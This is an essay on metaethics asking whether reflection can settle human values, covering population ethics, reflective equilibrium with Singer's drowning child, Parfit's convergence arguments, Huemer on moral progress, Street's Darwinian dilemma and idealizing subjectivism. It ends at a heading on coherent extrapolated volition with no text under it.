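# Whether philosophical reflection can settle what human values really are

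## What it means to ask what human values really are

People often disagree about what is good even when they accept the same facts. Some philosophers think enough reflection would settle much of this disagreement. Reflection here means examining one's values through argument, information, imagination and discussion, with a willingness to change them. Others expect reflection to leave people about as divided as before, or doubt that there is anything to discover. The dispute belongs mostly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them. It also matters in practice because later generations may be unable to reverse some choices, such as whether to settle other planets.

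One contested question is whether, other things equal, it is better to add happy people to the world. The philosopher Jan Narveson answered in 1973 with the slogan "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the thought behind the slogan the intuition of neutrality, and says that he shares it. Johann Frick defended Narveson's side in a Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). Pummer disagrees in *Adding Happy People*. He thinks that adding happy people makes the world better in one way, and that people have a significant reason to do it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, sorts the theories into five families. They range from the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being,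 to person-affecting views, which deny that there is any reason to add happy lives for their own sake.

Broome rejects the idea that the two camps are really arguing about facts, such as how crowded the earth is or how much one more person burdens everybody else. Existing people use up resources just as new ones do, yet almost everyone wants to keep existing people alive, so scarcity cannot explain why they treat the two so differently. He then builds a case with no relevant facts left to find out. Two worlds are alike except that one contains an extra person, whose life goes at a known level and whose existence makes nobody else better or worse off. Narveson and Pummer could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the world with her in it is better. Knight makes the general point in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*: nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral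 facts, so justifying them has to involve some appeal to human judgment.

Facts do determine how much it matters whether morality favours making happy people. Safer roads save people, many of whom go on to have children and grandchildren, and Broome points out that the total well-being of those descendants would generally far exceed that of the people saved. According to Pummer, there is an overwhelmingly strong reason to colonize other planets if morality favours making happy people, but little or none if Narveson is right that it does not.

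Argument can change someone's mind about a question that facts don't settle, as it did Broome's. Suppose that adding a person is neutral if their life would fall anywhere in a range from middling to quite good. World B is World A plus one woman whose life is in that range, so B is not worse than A. World C has the same people as B, but one man lives sixty years instead of eighty, and the woman's life is better by more than enough to make up for his loss. C is therefore better than B, so it can't be worse than A, because B would then be worse still. Yet compared with A, C takes twenty years from a man and adds a woman whose existence, according to the intuition, counts for nothing. That ought to be a change for the worse, but the supposedly neutral addition has cancelled the harm.

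Global warming will kill a great many people and will also change how many people ever live. On this kind of neutrality, the change in numbers would probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, so global warming would not count as bad. Broome finds that absurd. Without learning anything new about populations, he gives up the intuition as a claim about goodness, although he still finds it very attractive. He allows that a version about duty may be right, so a couple may do nothing wrong by staying childless even if their child would have made the world better.

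### Three readings of the question

"What human values really are" can mean what people now want, which surveys can measure. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) asked people to compare populations and found that they preferred both greater total welfare and greater average welfare. The preference for a higher average was so strong that, given a world where everyone was miserable, participants thought it better to create more people who would suffer than to leave things alone, provided that the newcomers raised the average. This shows how people judge, but not whether they would stand by the judgment after someone had spelled out what they were agreeing to.

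The phrase can also mean what people would want after reflection. In Caviola et al., even a prompt to reflect strengthened participants' preference for the population with the better total. Years of thought might strengthen that preference further or weaken it again. Some philosophers hold that value consists entirely in what people would want after reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith calls this idealizing subjectivism, the view that what an improved version of a person would value determines what is valuable for that person.

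"What human values really are" can also mean what is worth wanting, regardless of what anyone wants now or would want later. On this reading, everyone could reflect as well as possible, agree about population ethics, and still be wrong, which idealizing subjectivists hold is impossible.

Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether anything is worth wanting in that sense. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist about population ethics would say that at least one of Narveson and Pummer is mistaken, much as a person can be mistaken about the age of the earth.

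Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists have little else in common. Some think that all moral claims are false. Others think that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe anything. Still others, such as idealizing subjectivists, think that many moral claims are true, but that human attitudes make them true. An anti-realist therefore doesn't have to believe that everything is permissible.

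Realists and idealizing subjectivists can both be morally uncertain, which means being unsure which moral view is right rather than being unsure of ordinary facts. Someone who knows everything about Broome's two worlds and still cannot rank them is morally uncertain. If she is a realist, she is unsure what the truth is, whereas an idealizing subjectivist is unsure what she would conclude after thinking longer.

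### Reflective equilibrium and the drowning child

Reflective equilibrium is the standard account of how reflection works. A person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit, and the term refers to both this process and the resulting state. Nelson Goodman described the process in 1955 for the rules of deductive and inductive inference. John Rawls credited Goodman, named the process and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and says that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it by name.

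A handout for a Harvard course, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), breaks the basic version into five steps: collect moral judgments, filter them, propose principles, revise something where judgments and principles conflict, and repeat. A famous case from Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, is small enough to run through the steps. Start with three judgments that many people would accept:

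- **The pond.** A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. He could wade in at the cost of muddy clothes. It would be wrong to walk on.
- **The relief fund.** A shopper buys clothes that she does not need. The money could have saved a child ten thousand miles away. She has done nothing wrong.
- **Distance.** How far away a person is makes no moral difference to whether one must help.

The filter removes judgments that people make in ignorance of the facts, while upset, with hesitation, or with something to gain, along with those that change from day to day. The remaining judgments are called considered judgments. The relief-fund judgment might not pass, since most people who make it save money by it. But the filter is open to dispute, because, as the Harvard handout observes, excluding self-interested judgments biases it against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to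 pursue their own interest. Somebody with no money to give could also make the relief-fund judgment, so we will assume that it passes.

Singer then proposes the principle that if people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it. This principle explains our judgment about the pond. It also implies that the shopper acts wrongly, because it makes no exception for distance.

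The conflict may not be real if the two cases differ in some other way that matters. For instance, rescue at the pond may be more certain, and millions of other people could also give to the fund. On the second point, Singer argues that a passer-by is no less obliged to wade in because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. If we stipulate that the cost is the same, the rescue is equally certain, and nobody else can help, then distance is the only difference left, and the three judgments cannot all be true.

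Philosophers have defended each option. Singer gives up the relief-fund judgment and concludes that what most people call charity is a duty. Frances Kamm gives up the claim about distance. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she holds that morality allows people to act from a human perspective in which what is close matters more, and that people who take this perspective acquire strong duties to those near them.

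The least popular option is to give up the judgment that a passer-by must save the child drowning in the pond, though some views imply it. Timmerman notes in the journal *Analysis* that moral libertarians have to reject Singer's principle about preventing harm, and that the existing arguments for rejecting it rely on the highly controversial claim that people's only duty is not to inflict harm. If that is their only duty, a passer-by who walks on is callous but has violated no duty. Timmerman himself argues that the near-universal intuition about the pond does not by itself establish a principle as general as Singer's.

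The method has no rule for deciding which of the three to give up. When principles and judgments clash, Rawls writes, "we have a choice", and even the convictions that people treat as fixed are open to revision. The Harvard handout lists some ways of choosing: picking arbitrarily, making the change that seems most plausible, or making the change that really is most plausible. The last helps only people who already know which change that is. An encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, favors whatever seems most likely to be true to the person reflecting, a standard that Singer and Kamm could both claim to have met.

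Rawls asked for more than a neat fit with existing opinions. In what he called wide reflective equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, ideally all of them. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added background theories about such things as personal identity and the role of morality in society. Singer, for example, takes from J. O. Urmson the suggestion that societies enforce the duties without which their members could not live together, and helping foreigners is not one of those duties. Singer thinks this may explain where the relief-fund judgment comes from without justifying it, which is a reason to trust the judgment less. That reason is hardly decisive, since someone on Kamm's side can reply that the pond judgment has a social history too. The wider method gives a person more reasons to consider, but the person still has to decide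 how much weight each one deserves.

Rawls warned that a reflective equilibrium is not necessarily stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection might affect which principles the person settles on. He described the enterprise as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Some realists, including David Brink, think the method can provide evidence of such truths. Two people can therefore follow the same steps and disagree about whether they are finding out what is worth wanting or what they want.

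### Four claims that can come apart

Anyone who says that reflection can settle what human values really are, and that this will guide what humanity does, is making four claims at once:

1. There are answers.
2. Reflection can reach them.
3. Different people who reflect would reach the same ones.
4. They would do so, and act on them, before anyone makes choices that nobody can undo.

There could be answers that reflection cannot reach. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the worrying example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and devoted his life to such questions, yet still thought that slavery was justified. If slavery was wrong whatever Aristotle thought, then one of history's most careful thinkers missed the answer. A defender of reflection can fairly reply that he needed more time or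 better critics, since later people did come to reject slavery. But neither would help if the obstacle were built into human judgment itself. For example, the true view about population might be one that every human finds repugnant, so that people reject it whenever an argument leads to it.

Reflection could also yield answers without bringing people to agree. If Kamm is right about distance and got there by thinking hard, then the same method led Singer, who also thought hard, away from the answer. And if idealizing subjectivism is true, each person's reflection may correctly reveal what is valuable for that person, which may differ from what is valuable for others.

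The claims are logically separate, but evidence about one can bear on another. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they did not, he says, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. Convergence would be weaker evidence for such a fact than failure to converge would be against it, because people who share a bias will also agree.

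Finally, even if people are capable of agreeing on the right answers, they might do so too late. MacAskill has proposed a long reflection, a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. He has suggested lengths from ten thousand to a million years, but there is no guarantee that those choices can be delayed that long. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA also excerpts, thinks that most expected future suffering comes from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. He thinks comparatively little comes from people carrying out a plan after years of careful thought. Even if people agreed in time, they would still have to act on their conclusions. Singer was sure of his conclusion about famine, but he expected very few people to do everything it required.

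## The view that reflection can discover answers

The most hopeful moral realists think that moral questions have answers, that careful thought can find them, and that people who think carefully enough will mostly agree about them. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at Oxford, defended this position for decades. He began by explaining why people had reached so little agreement.

In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the last section of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that belief in God kept people from reasoning freely about morality. He says that ethics without religion has hardly begun, because open disbelief by a majority is recent, and that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. Allan Gibbard, reviewing Parfit's later work in the London Review of Books, quotes him calling it "the youngest and the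 least advanced" of the sciences. Parfit says that nobody can yet predict whether everyone will come to agree about ethics, as in mathematics, and concludes only that high hopes are not irrational.

The argument supports only that modest conclusion. The subject's youth would explain why philosophers still disagree, but a young subject may also have nothing to discover. Ethics without scripture isn't entirely new either, since Aristotle defended slavery without appealing to scripture. To turn the hope into an expectation, Parfit needed evidence that the main disagreements were shallower than they looked. He tried to provide it in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011.

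### Parfit's argument that rival theories agree

Moral philosophers commonly identify as Kantians, contractualists or consequentialists. Parfit had to change all three theories to get their best versions, which he thought agree about which acts are wrong. He thought the theories' defenders had been "climbing the mountain on different sides", a phrase that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in its review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

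Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone act on his maxim, the policy behind his act. Parfit objects that a bad policy can lie behind a good act. An egoist whose only policy is to benefit himself could not will that everyone act on that policy, so by Kant's test he acts wrongly even when he pays a debt. Parfit therefore replaces the agent's maxim with general principles and requires that everyone, not only the agent, could rationally will them. Setiya (2018) states the result, which Parfit calls the Kantian Contractualist Formula, in *Wrong-making Reasons*: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will."

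According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon allowed objections to a principle only on the basis of its effects on a single person, so that many small complaints could not add up to outweigh one large one. Parfit drops this restriction.

Parfit has in mind rule consequentialism, which says people should follow the rules whose acceptance would make things go best. As Brad Hooker explains in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, is not one of the theories that converge. If a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five, an act consequentialist may have to approve. Parfit argues that a rule permitting such killings would make people afraid of their doctors, so the best rules forbid them.

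With these changes made, he derives rule consequentialism from the Kantian formula:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. Some principles are "optimific", which means that if everyone accepted them, things would go best from an impartial point of view.
4. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will that everyone accept these principles.
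5. Nobody has conflicting reasons, such as reasons of self-interest, that decisively outweigh the impartial ones.
6. For any principle that would make things go significantly worse, somebody lacks sufficient reason to will it.
7. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

If a lifeboat can reach either one person stranded on a rock or five people stranded on another, but not both, the five have every reason to reject a principle of saving the one. The one has a strong personal reason to reject a principle of saving the five, but she also has an impartial reason to accept it, and Parfit thinks she could rationally do either. Saving the five is therefore the only principle that all six could rationally will.

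Parfit adds that nobody could reasonably reject the optimific principles, so they also meet Scanlon's test. He calls the combined view the Triple Theory. According to *On What Matters by Derek Parfit* in Philosophy Now, the theory holds that an act is wrong just when it violates a principle that is optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable. Parfit also drew practical conclusions. The Times Higher Education review of the first two volumes lists some of what he thought mattered most, including that rich people give up some luxuries and stop overheating the atmosphere.

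Premises 4 and 5 are the most open to doubt. Anyone who thinks that all reasons come from a person's own desires will reject premise 4, since some people care nothing for strangers. Parfit opens the book by arguing at length against that view of reasons. Premise 5 is hard to accept if the person alone on the rock is your daughter. You might well think that you have decisive reason not to will a principle that leaves her there. If that is right, there is no principle for this case that everyone could will.

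Michael Ridge attacks the consequentialist side of Parfit's argument in *Climb every mountain?* (2009). Parfit asks what would happen if everyone accepted a principle, but Ridge thinks a plausible rule consequentialism must consider every possible level of acceptance. A rule against all violence might be ideal if everyone followed it but disastrous if a tenth of the population did not. A rule consequentialist who considers both cases may choose different principles from a Kantian who considers only the first.

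McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, describe Parfit's aim as showing that the three theories are compatible when "suitably interpreted". That interpretation changes the theories substantially. A contractualist who accepted Scanlon's theory because he didn't want numbers to outweigh individuals loses the feature that attracted him, and Parfit's proof gives him no reason to regard the revised theory as his own view. Even people who accept the Triple Theory could still disagree about why an act is wrong.

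They could also disagree about population. Which principles are optimific depends on which outcomes are best, and Narveson and Pummer disagree about that. Each could accept every step of the derivation and then use it to support his own conclusion about making happy people. So the Triple Theory might unite three accounts of right and wrong and still leave much of the question of what is valuable unresolved.

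### Agreement under ideal conditions

Parfit also thought that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. One of his favourite examples was the belief that suffering is bad in itself. Friedrich Nietzsche often wrote as though suffering were good, so Parfit spent a chapter arguing that Nietzsche disagreed less than he seems to, and that where he did disagree, something had distorted his judgment.

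The claim allows for some disagreement. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) repeats that some normative questions are indeterminate, meaning they have no answer. If two people argue over such a question and each thinks the other has missed the truth, both are mistaken.

The claim mattered a great deal to Parfit because he thought people recognise moral truths by thinking about them, much as they recognise that a proof is valid. He did not think anyone perceives these truths or infers them from experiments. So if two people met all his conditions and found opposite things obvious, neither could point to an instrument or an observation to show that the other's judgment was at fault. Parfit accepted that it would then be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths, or that there are any.

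Parfit also thought the alternative was bleak. In *On What Matters* he writes that naturalism, which identifies moral facts with natural ones, and non-cognitivism, on which moral claims express attitudes, are both "close to Nihilism". The New York Review of Books's review of the book reports his view that if there are only desires and beliefs about what matters, nothing can truly matter, however much people care about it. He said that in that case he and others would have wasted much of their lives. Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* (2017) mentions one way failed convergence could lead to the conclusion that nothing matters. Perhaps talk about value commits people to the claim that they would agree in ideal conditions, and they would not. An idealizing subjectivist would think these worries exaggerated, since on that view things matter because people would value them under ideal conditions.

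Parfit was troubled enough by his colleagues' disagreement to write a third volume of *On What Matters* about it. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he tried to show that there is less disagreement than there appears to be, and argued that Gibbard, a non-cognitivist, and Peter Railton, a naturalist, very nearly agreed with him. Other critics made clear they thought he was wrong.

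A claim about conditions that nobody has ever met is difficult to test. The condition about distorting influences makes it harder still. If the main sign that something distorted Nietzsche's judgment is that he wrote in praise of suffering, no disagreement could count against the claim. Parfit needs a way to identify distortion that does not depend on knowing the answer. Self-interest and false religious beliefs may be identifiable in this way, but it is much less clear that they account for the dispute between Narveson and Pummer.

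### Huemer's argument from moral progress

Michael Huemer thinks the convergence Parfit hoped for is well under way and visible in history. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he argues that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

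His evidence covers several centuries and many issues. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages and routinely used torture to investigate crimes. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half of the world's countries are now. Attitudes have changed along with practices. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel, which no respectable politician could contemplate today.

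Huemer thinks this pattern is too orderly to be chance, because the changes fit a single moral outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. Genes cannot explain them either. Racial attitudes in the United States changed within a few decades, and there is no reason to think that racists in the 1960s started having fewer children than everyone else.

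His own explanation assumes that people have some ability to work things out by reason alone, as in mathematics, and that this ability extends a little way into ethics. Emotion and culture usually overwhelm it, but some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice an error the rest of their society has missed. They seldom see very far. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Reformers like him tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation starts from there.

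Huemer says that slavery's injustice explains abolition in the sense that it made abolition predictable. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, that slavery is seriously unjust, and that people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. This explanation does not require injustice to act as a physical force.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are not persuaded by such arguments. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, they offer several other explanations for the same history.

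One possible explanation for the spread of liberal values is accident. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Huemer would say that an accident cannot explain why values changed in the same direction on so many issues. But liberal values may have spread together as the countries that held them gained power, in which case a single accident could explain all of these changes.

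Another possible explanation for the trend toward liberal values is economic. Huemer considers the suggestion that industrial economies had no use for slavery, and replies that anyone who accepts it will need separate explanations for women's suffrage, the decline of torture, and so on. MacAskill and Moorhouse hypothesize more simply that societies with liberal and egalitarian views do better economically in an industrial or post-industrial world. A single cause would then favour the whole outlook. Huemer points out that rich aristocrats were usually not liberal, but this counts only against the idea that personal wealth makes people liberal, not the idea that a certain kind of economy rewards liberal societies. The economic explanation also implies that the trend might stop if human labour stopped being valuable.

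People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation that it should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, so their decisions are not independent discoveries of the same truth. This weakens Huemer's argument from the number of countries. But conformity does not explain why the pressure went in a liberal direction to begin with, and Huemer's story about reformers is most plausible as an explanation of that.

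Finally, people whose values come from their own time will tend to see history as progress toward those values. Huemer himself says that nobody may vouch for their culture using beliefs it gave them. He can reply that the trend toward liberal values is real even if someone deplores it. He adds that liberal values look like the removal of bias rather than another bias. Evolution and culture would both lead people to think their own group superior, so the belief that everyone is equal looks more like a product of reason. But industrial economies could still reward a belief that goes against evolved instincts.

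Even on Huemer's account, the process may not go far enough. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year on factory farms. Slaves, women and colonised peoples could also protest, strike and argue for themselves, which chickens and people who will never exist cannot do. If past progress depended on victims speaking up, it gives little reason to expect progress in population ethics.

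### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Huemer assumes that people have some ability to detect moral truths. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot give a believable account of how evolved creatures came to have one. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the moral truth or that it is related.
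3. If it is unrelated, most of our value judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it is related, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism cannot accommodate what we know about the origin of our values.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgments that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who help us. Hardly anyone believes the reverse, that we owe more to strangers than to our own children, and creatures who did would have left few descendants. In her account, selection acted on simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird feels toward feeding its chicks, rather than on full-blown moral beliefs. These tendencies then influenced what people believe when they reflect. If humans had evolved to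 live like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

A realist might say that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, so that it could get there only by luck. The obvious reply is that people can steer, because they can reflect on their instincts and reject some. She agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But reflection consists in judging some values by others, and if the whole stock is unreliable, so are the values used to judge the rest. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reflective equilibrium to discover independent truths.

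The realist might say instead that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street calls this the tracking account. Her alternative, the adaptive link account, is that a judgment such as "I should help those who help me" was useful because it got people to return favours. It worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and would have worked equally well whether or not it was true. She considers this explanation simpler, clearer and more informative, because it doesn't rely on moral truths and it shows why people make these judgments rather than others.

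Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, a position that a later section covers. Realists have tried to avoid this conclusion by disputing several steps of her argument.

### How realists reply

Parfit suggested that natural selection favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. This is more plausible for some kinds of reasons than for others. Someone who sees fresh tracks and concludes that a lion is near is responding to evidence, and is more likely to survive as a result. Parfit assumes that the same ability lets people recognise reasons to care about strangers. Artiga defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

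Another objection is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, describes a common response: if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief, and few people are willing to say that what counts as evidence depends on our attitudes. Huemer argues similarly that people know mathematical truths even though numbers don't cause anything. Street's defenders can answer that an ancestor who saw three lions go into a cave and two come out had to subtract correctly to stay safe, whereas nothing comparable explains why true moral beliefs would have helped anyone survive.

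In *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), David Enoch proposes that a third factor explains the match between belief and truth, without either having produced the other. He assumes that survival, or whatever selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave people beliefs that promote survival, so those beliefs tended to point toward something good. The match is then no great coincidence, even though people's ancestors didn't detect any moral facts.

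This assumes that survival is good, a value judgment that selection would have produced whether or not it was true. Enoch can fairly reply that nobody could explain why eyesight is reliable without relying on some beliefs that come from eyesight. But other creatures could use the same defence. If intelligent ants believed that only the colony mattered, they could argue that selection favoured colonies, that the colony's success is good, and that their moral beliefs are therefore reliable. Enoch admits that his explanation leaves some luck unexplained, but he thinks this is much less luck than Street's argument requires.

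Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer concede far more to Street. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), they accept that evolution casts doubt on many common moral judgments, including some about family and retaliation. They make an exception for the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Selection would hardly favour people who treated strangers' children like their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people discovered the principle by reason, a general ability that evolved because it was useful for other things and that also lets people do advanced mathematics.

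Their reply assumes that reason can reach moral truths and that no other debunking explanation accounts for the appeal of impartiality, though the economic and social explanations that MacAskill and Moorhouse offer for liberal values might do so. The principle also gives everyone's good equal weight without specifying what is good for anyone. If the answer is that pain is bad, Street has an evolutionary explanation for that belief too, and she argues against a realist understanding of it in part of her paper.

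Enoch's reply and that of de Lazari-Radek and Singer are in tension. If, as Enoch argues, beliefs are trustworthy because selection steered people toward something good, then there is some support for the feeling that we owe more to those close to us, such as the child in the pond, than to a child ten thousand miles away. That feeling is suspect if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that the trustworthy beliefs are those selection cannot explain. Realists could therefore refute Street's argument and still not know whether to side with Kamm or with Singer.

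Parfit also answered Street by questioning whether evolution explains the moral beliefs he cared about. Richard Yetter Chappell, who is also a realist, considers this a mistake. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), he objects that it leaves Parfit's view vulnerable to empirical findings. If moral facts cause nothing, every cause of a moral belief, evolutionary or not, raises the same doubt. Parfit replied that we don't know enough about the other possible causes to assume that they are all unrelated to the truth. Chappell asks what sort of natural cause could be related to it.

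Scanlon's version of realism does not rely on a tracking relation. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his view escapes Street's dilemma as she formulates it but faces another version. At most, these replies show that evolution has not ruled out finding moral truths through reflection, and each needs at least one assumption that a sceptic would not accept.

### Disagreements that rest on factual error

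Optimists can also point out that many moral disagreements come from different factual beliefs or mistakes in reasoning rather than different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Better evidence could lead them to agree without either changing their values. Other people disagree because one of them has reasoned badly from principles they share, and would see the mistake if someone pointed it out.

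Some of the cruelty in Huemer's history seems to have depended on factual beliefs. A judge who tortured a suspected witch believed that witches existed and that she could name others. Without those beliefs, he would have had no reason to torture her for the names. Executing people for gathering sticks on the Sabbath depended on beliefs about what God had commanded. It is harder to find a factual mistake behind hanging somebody for stealing a cabbage.

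This helps Parfit's case, because knowing the facts was one of his ideal conditions, and disagreements that would disappear under that condition are not evidence against him. Counting present-day moral disputes therefore also exaggerates how far apart people's basic values are.

Agreement can be misleading for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that nearly everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but that these are useful to people with very different aims. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, while others think it goes well when desires are satisfied. Both groups can support curing a disease, and they might work together for centuries on improvements of that kind. Once those ran out, the hedonists might want to turn people into beings in constant, undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. The other group would regard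 that as a disaster, even though both could know exactly what such a life would be like.

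## The view that our considered judgments make the answers

Hedonists and their opponents could know everything about a life of undifferentiated bliss and still disagree about whether to create lives like that. A realist thinks that at least one side is mistaken. An idealizing subjectivist thinks that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after reflecting well enough, so both sides could be right about what is valuable for themselves.

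Anyone persuaded by Street has a reason to favor this view. If our attitudes make things valuable, nobody has to explain how evolution could have led those attitudes to match an independent moral truth.

*On the limits of idealized values* gives a more exact definition. Something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes toward it after an idealization procedure, an imagined process that improves the person. Depending on the theory, the attitudes might be desires, judgments or plans, and the procedure might give the person full information, a vivid imagination, or a very long time to argue. "Relative to a person" means that the thing gives that person, but perhaps nobody else, reasons to act.

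This view differs from Parfit's over the word "because". Parfit expected nearly everyone to believe, under ideal conditions, that suffering is bad, so he could more or less accept the "if and only if". But he thought people would believe this because suffering is bad, whereas an idealizing subjectivist thinks suffering is bad for people because they would reject it under those conditions. Parfit and the subjectivist could agree about every case and still disagree about which fact explains the other.

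On this view perfect reflection can't be mistaken, so someone could reflect perfectly and still arrive at terrible values. Aristotle was mistaken about slavery if more information or better arguments would have changed his mind. Otherwise he made no mistake relative to his own values, though the people he would have enslaved had every reason to resist. Carlsmith accepts a similar conclusion about a perfectly coherent person who wants as much suffering as possible. Subjectivists can argue about how many such people there could be, but he thinks they must admit that some are possible.

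### What each theory improves

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring this approach. Mill thought that the better of two things for a person is the one they would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both and set moral considerations aside. Later philosophers disagreed about what else to improve in the person choosing, besides their acquaintance with the options.

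Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) imagines an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, pictures them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone. On this view, an act is right if any such observer would approve of it. Firth is a forerunner of idealizing subjectivism rather than an example of it, because his observer is no particular person and he took moral claims to be true for everyone alike.

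In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A woman who dreads all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the dread. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton also imagined a person with full information, but he asked what that person would want their actual self to want. This avoids implying that a lost person should not want a map because, if they knew everything, they would have no use for one. Their fully informed self would want their actual self to look for a map.

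In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis improved only people's imagination, so that something is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith's ideal person in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is fully rational, with the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together into a unified whole. Smith thought that when we talk about moral reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. Such a theory can still satisfy Carlsmith's definition, as long as the desires explain the value.

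### Being wrong about one's own values

If whatever a person wants were automatically good for them, nobody could want the wrong thing. Idealization allows for such mistakes, and Carlsmith gives examples using several invented people.

Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is really an unconscious robot that aliens built. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way, so his trips to the park with Doggo don't achieve what he values.

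Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail, and she wishes she didn't. If her improved self would no longer have the desire, the co-worker's failure has no value for Harriet, even while she longs for it.

Francene prefers vacationing in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she has a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay a little to exchange it for San Francisco, a little more for New York, and a little more to get Los Angeles back. She ends up with the ticket she started with and less money. If she would give up one of these preferences on reflection, she is wrong to act on it now.

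These cases call for different kinds of correction. Alfred lacks only a fact. Harriet may know all the facts, and correcting her means letting her desire about her desires override the other one. Francene could make her circular preferences consistent by giving up any one of the three, and each choice gives her a different favourite city. Carlsmith says that she would put New York first, but nothing in the three preferences requires that. He suspects that idealizing subjectivism gets some of its appeal from cases like Alfred's, in which improving people only means helping them get what they already want. The theory also has to determine what Harriet and Francene should want.

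### Coherent extrapolated volition

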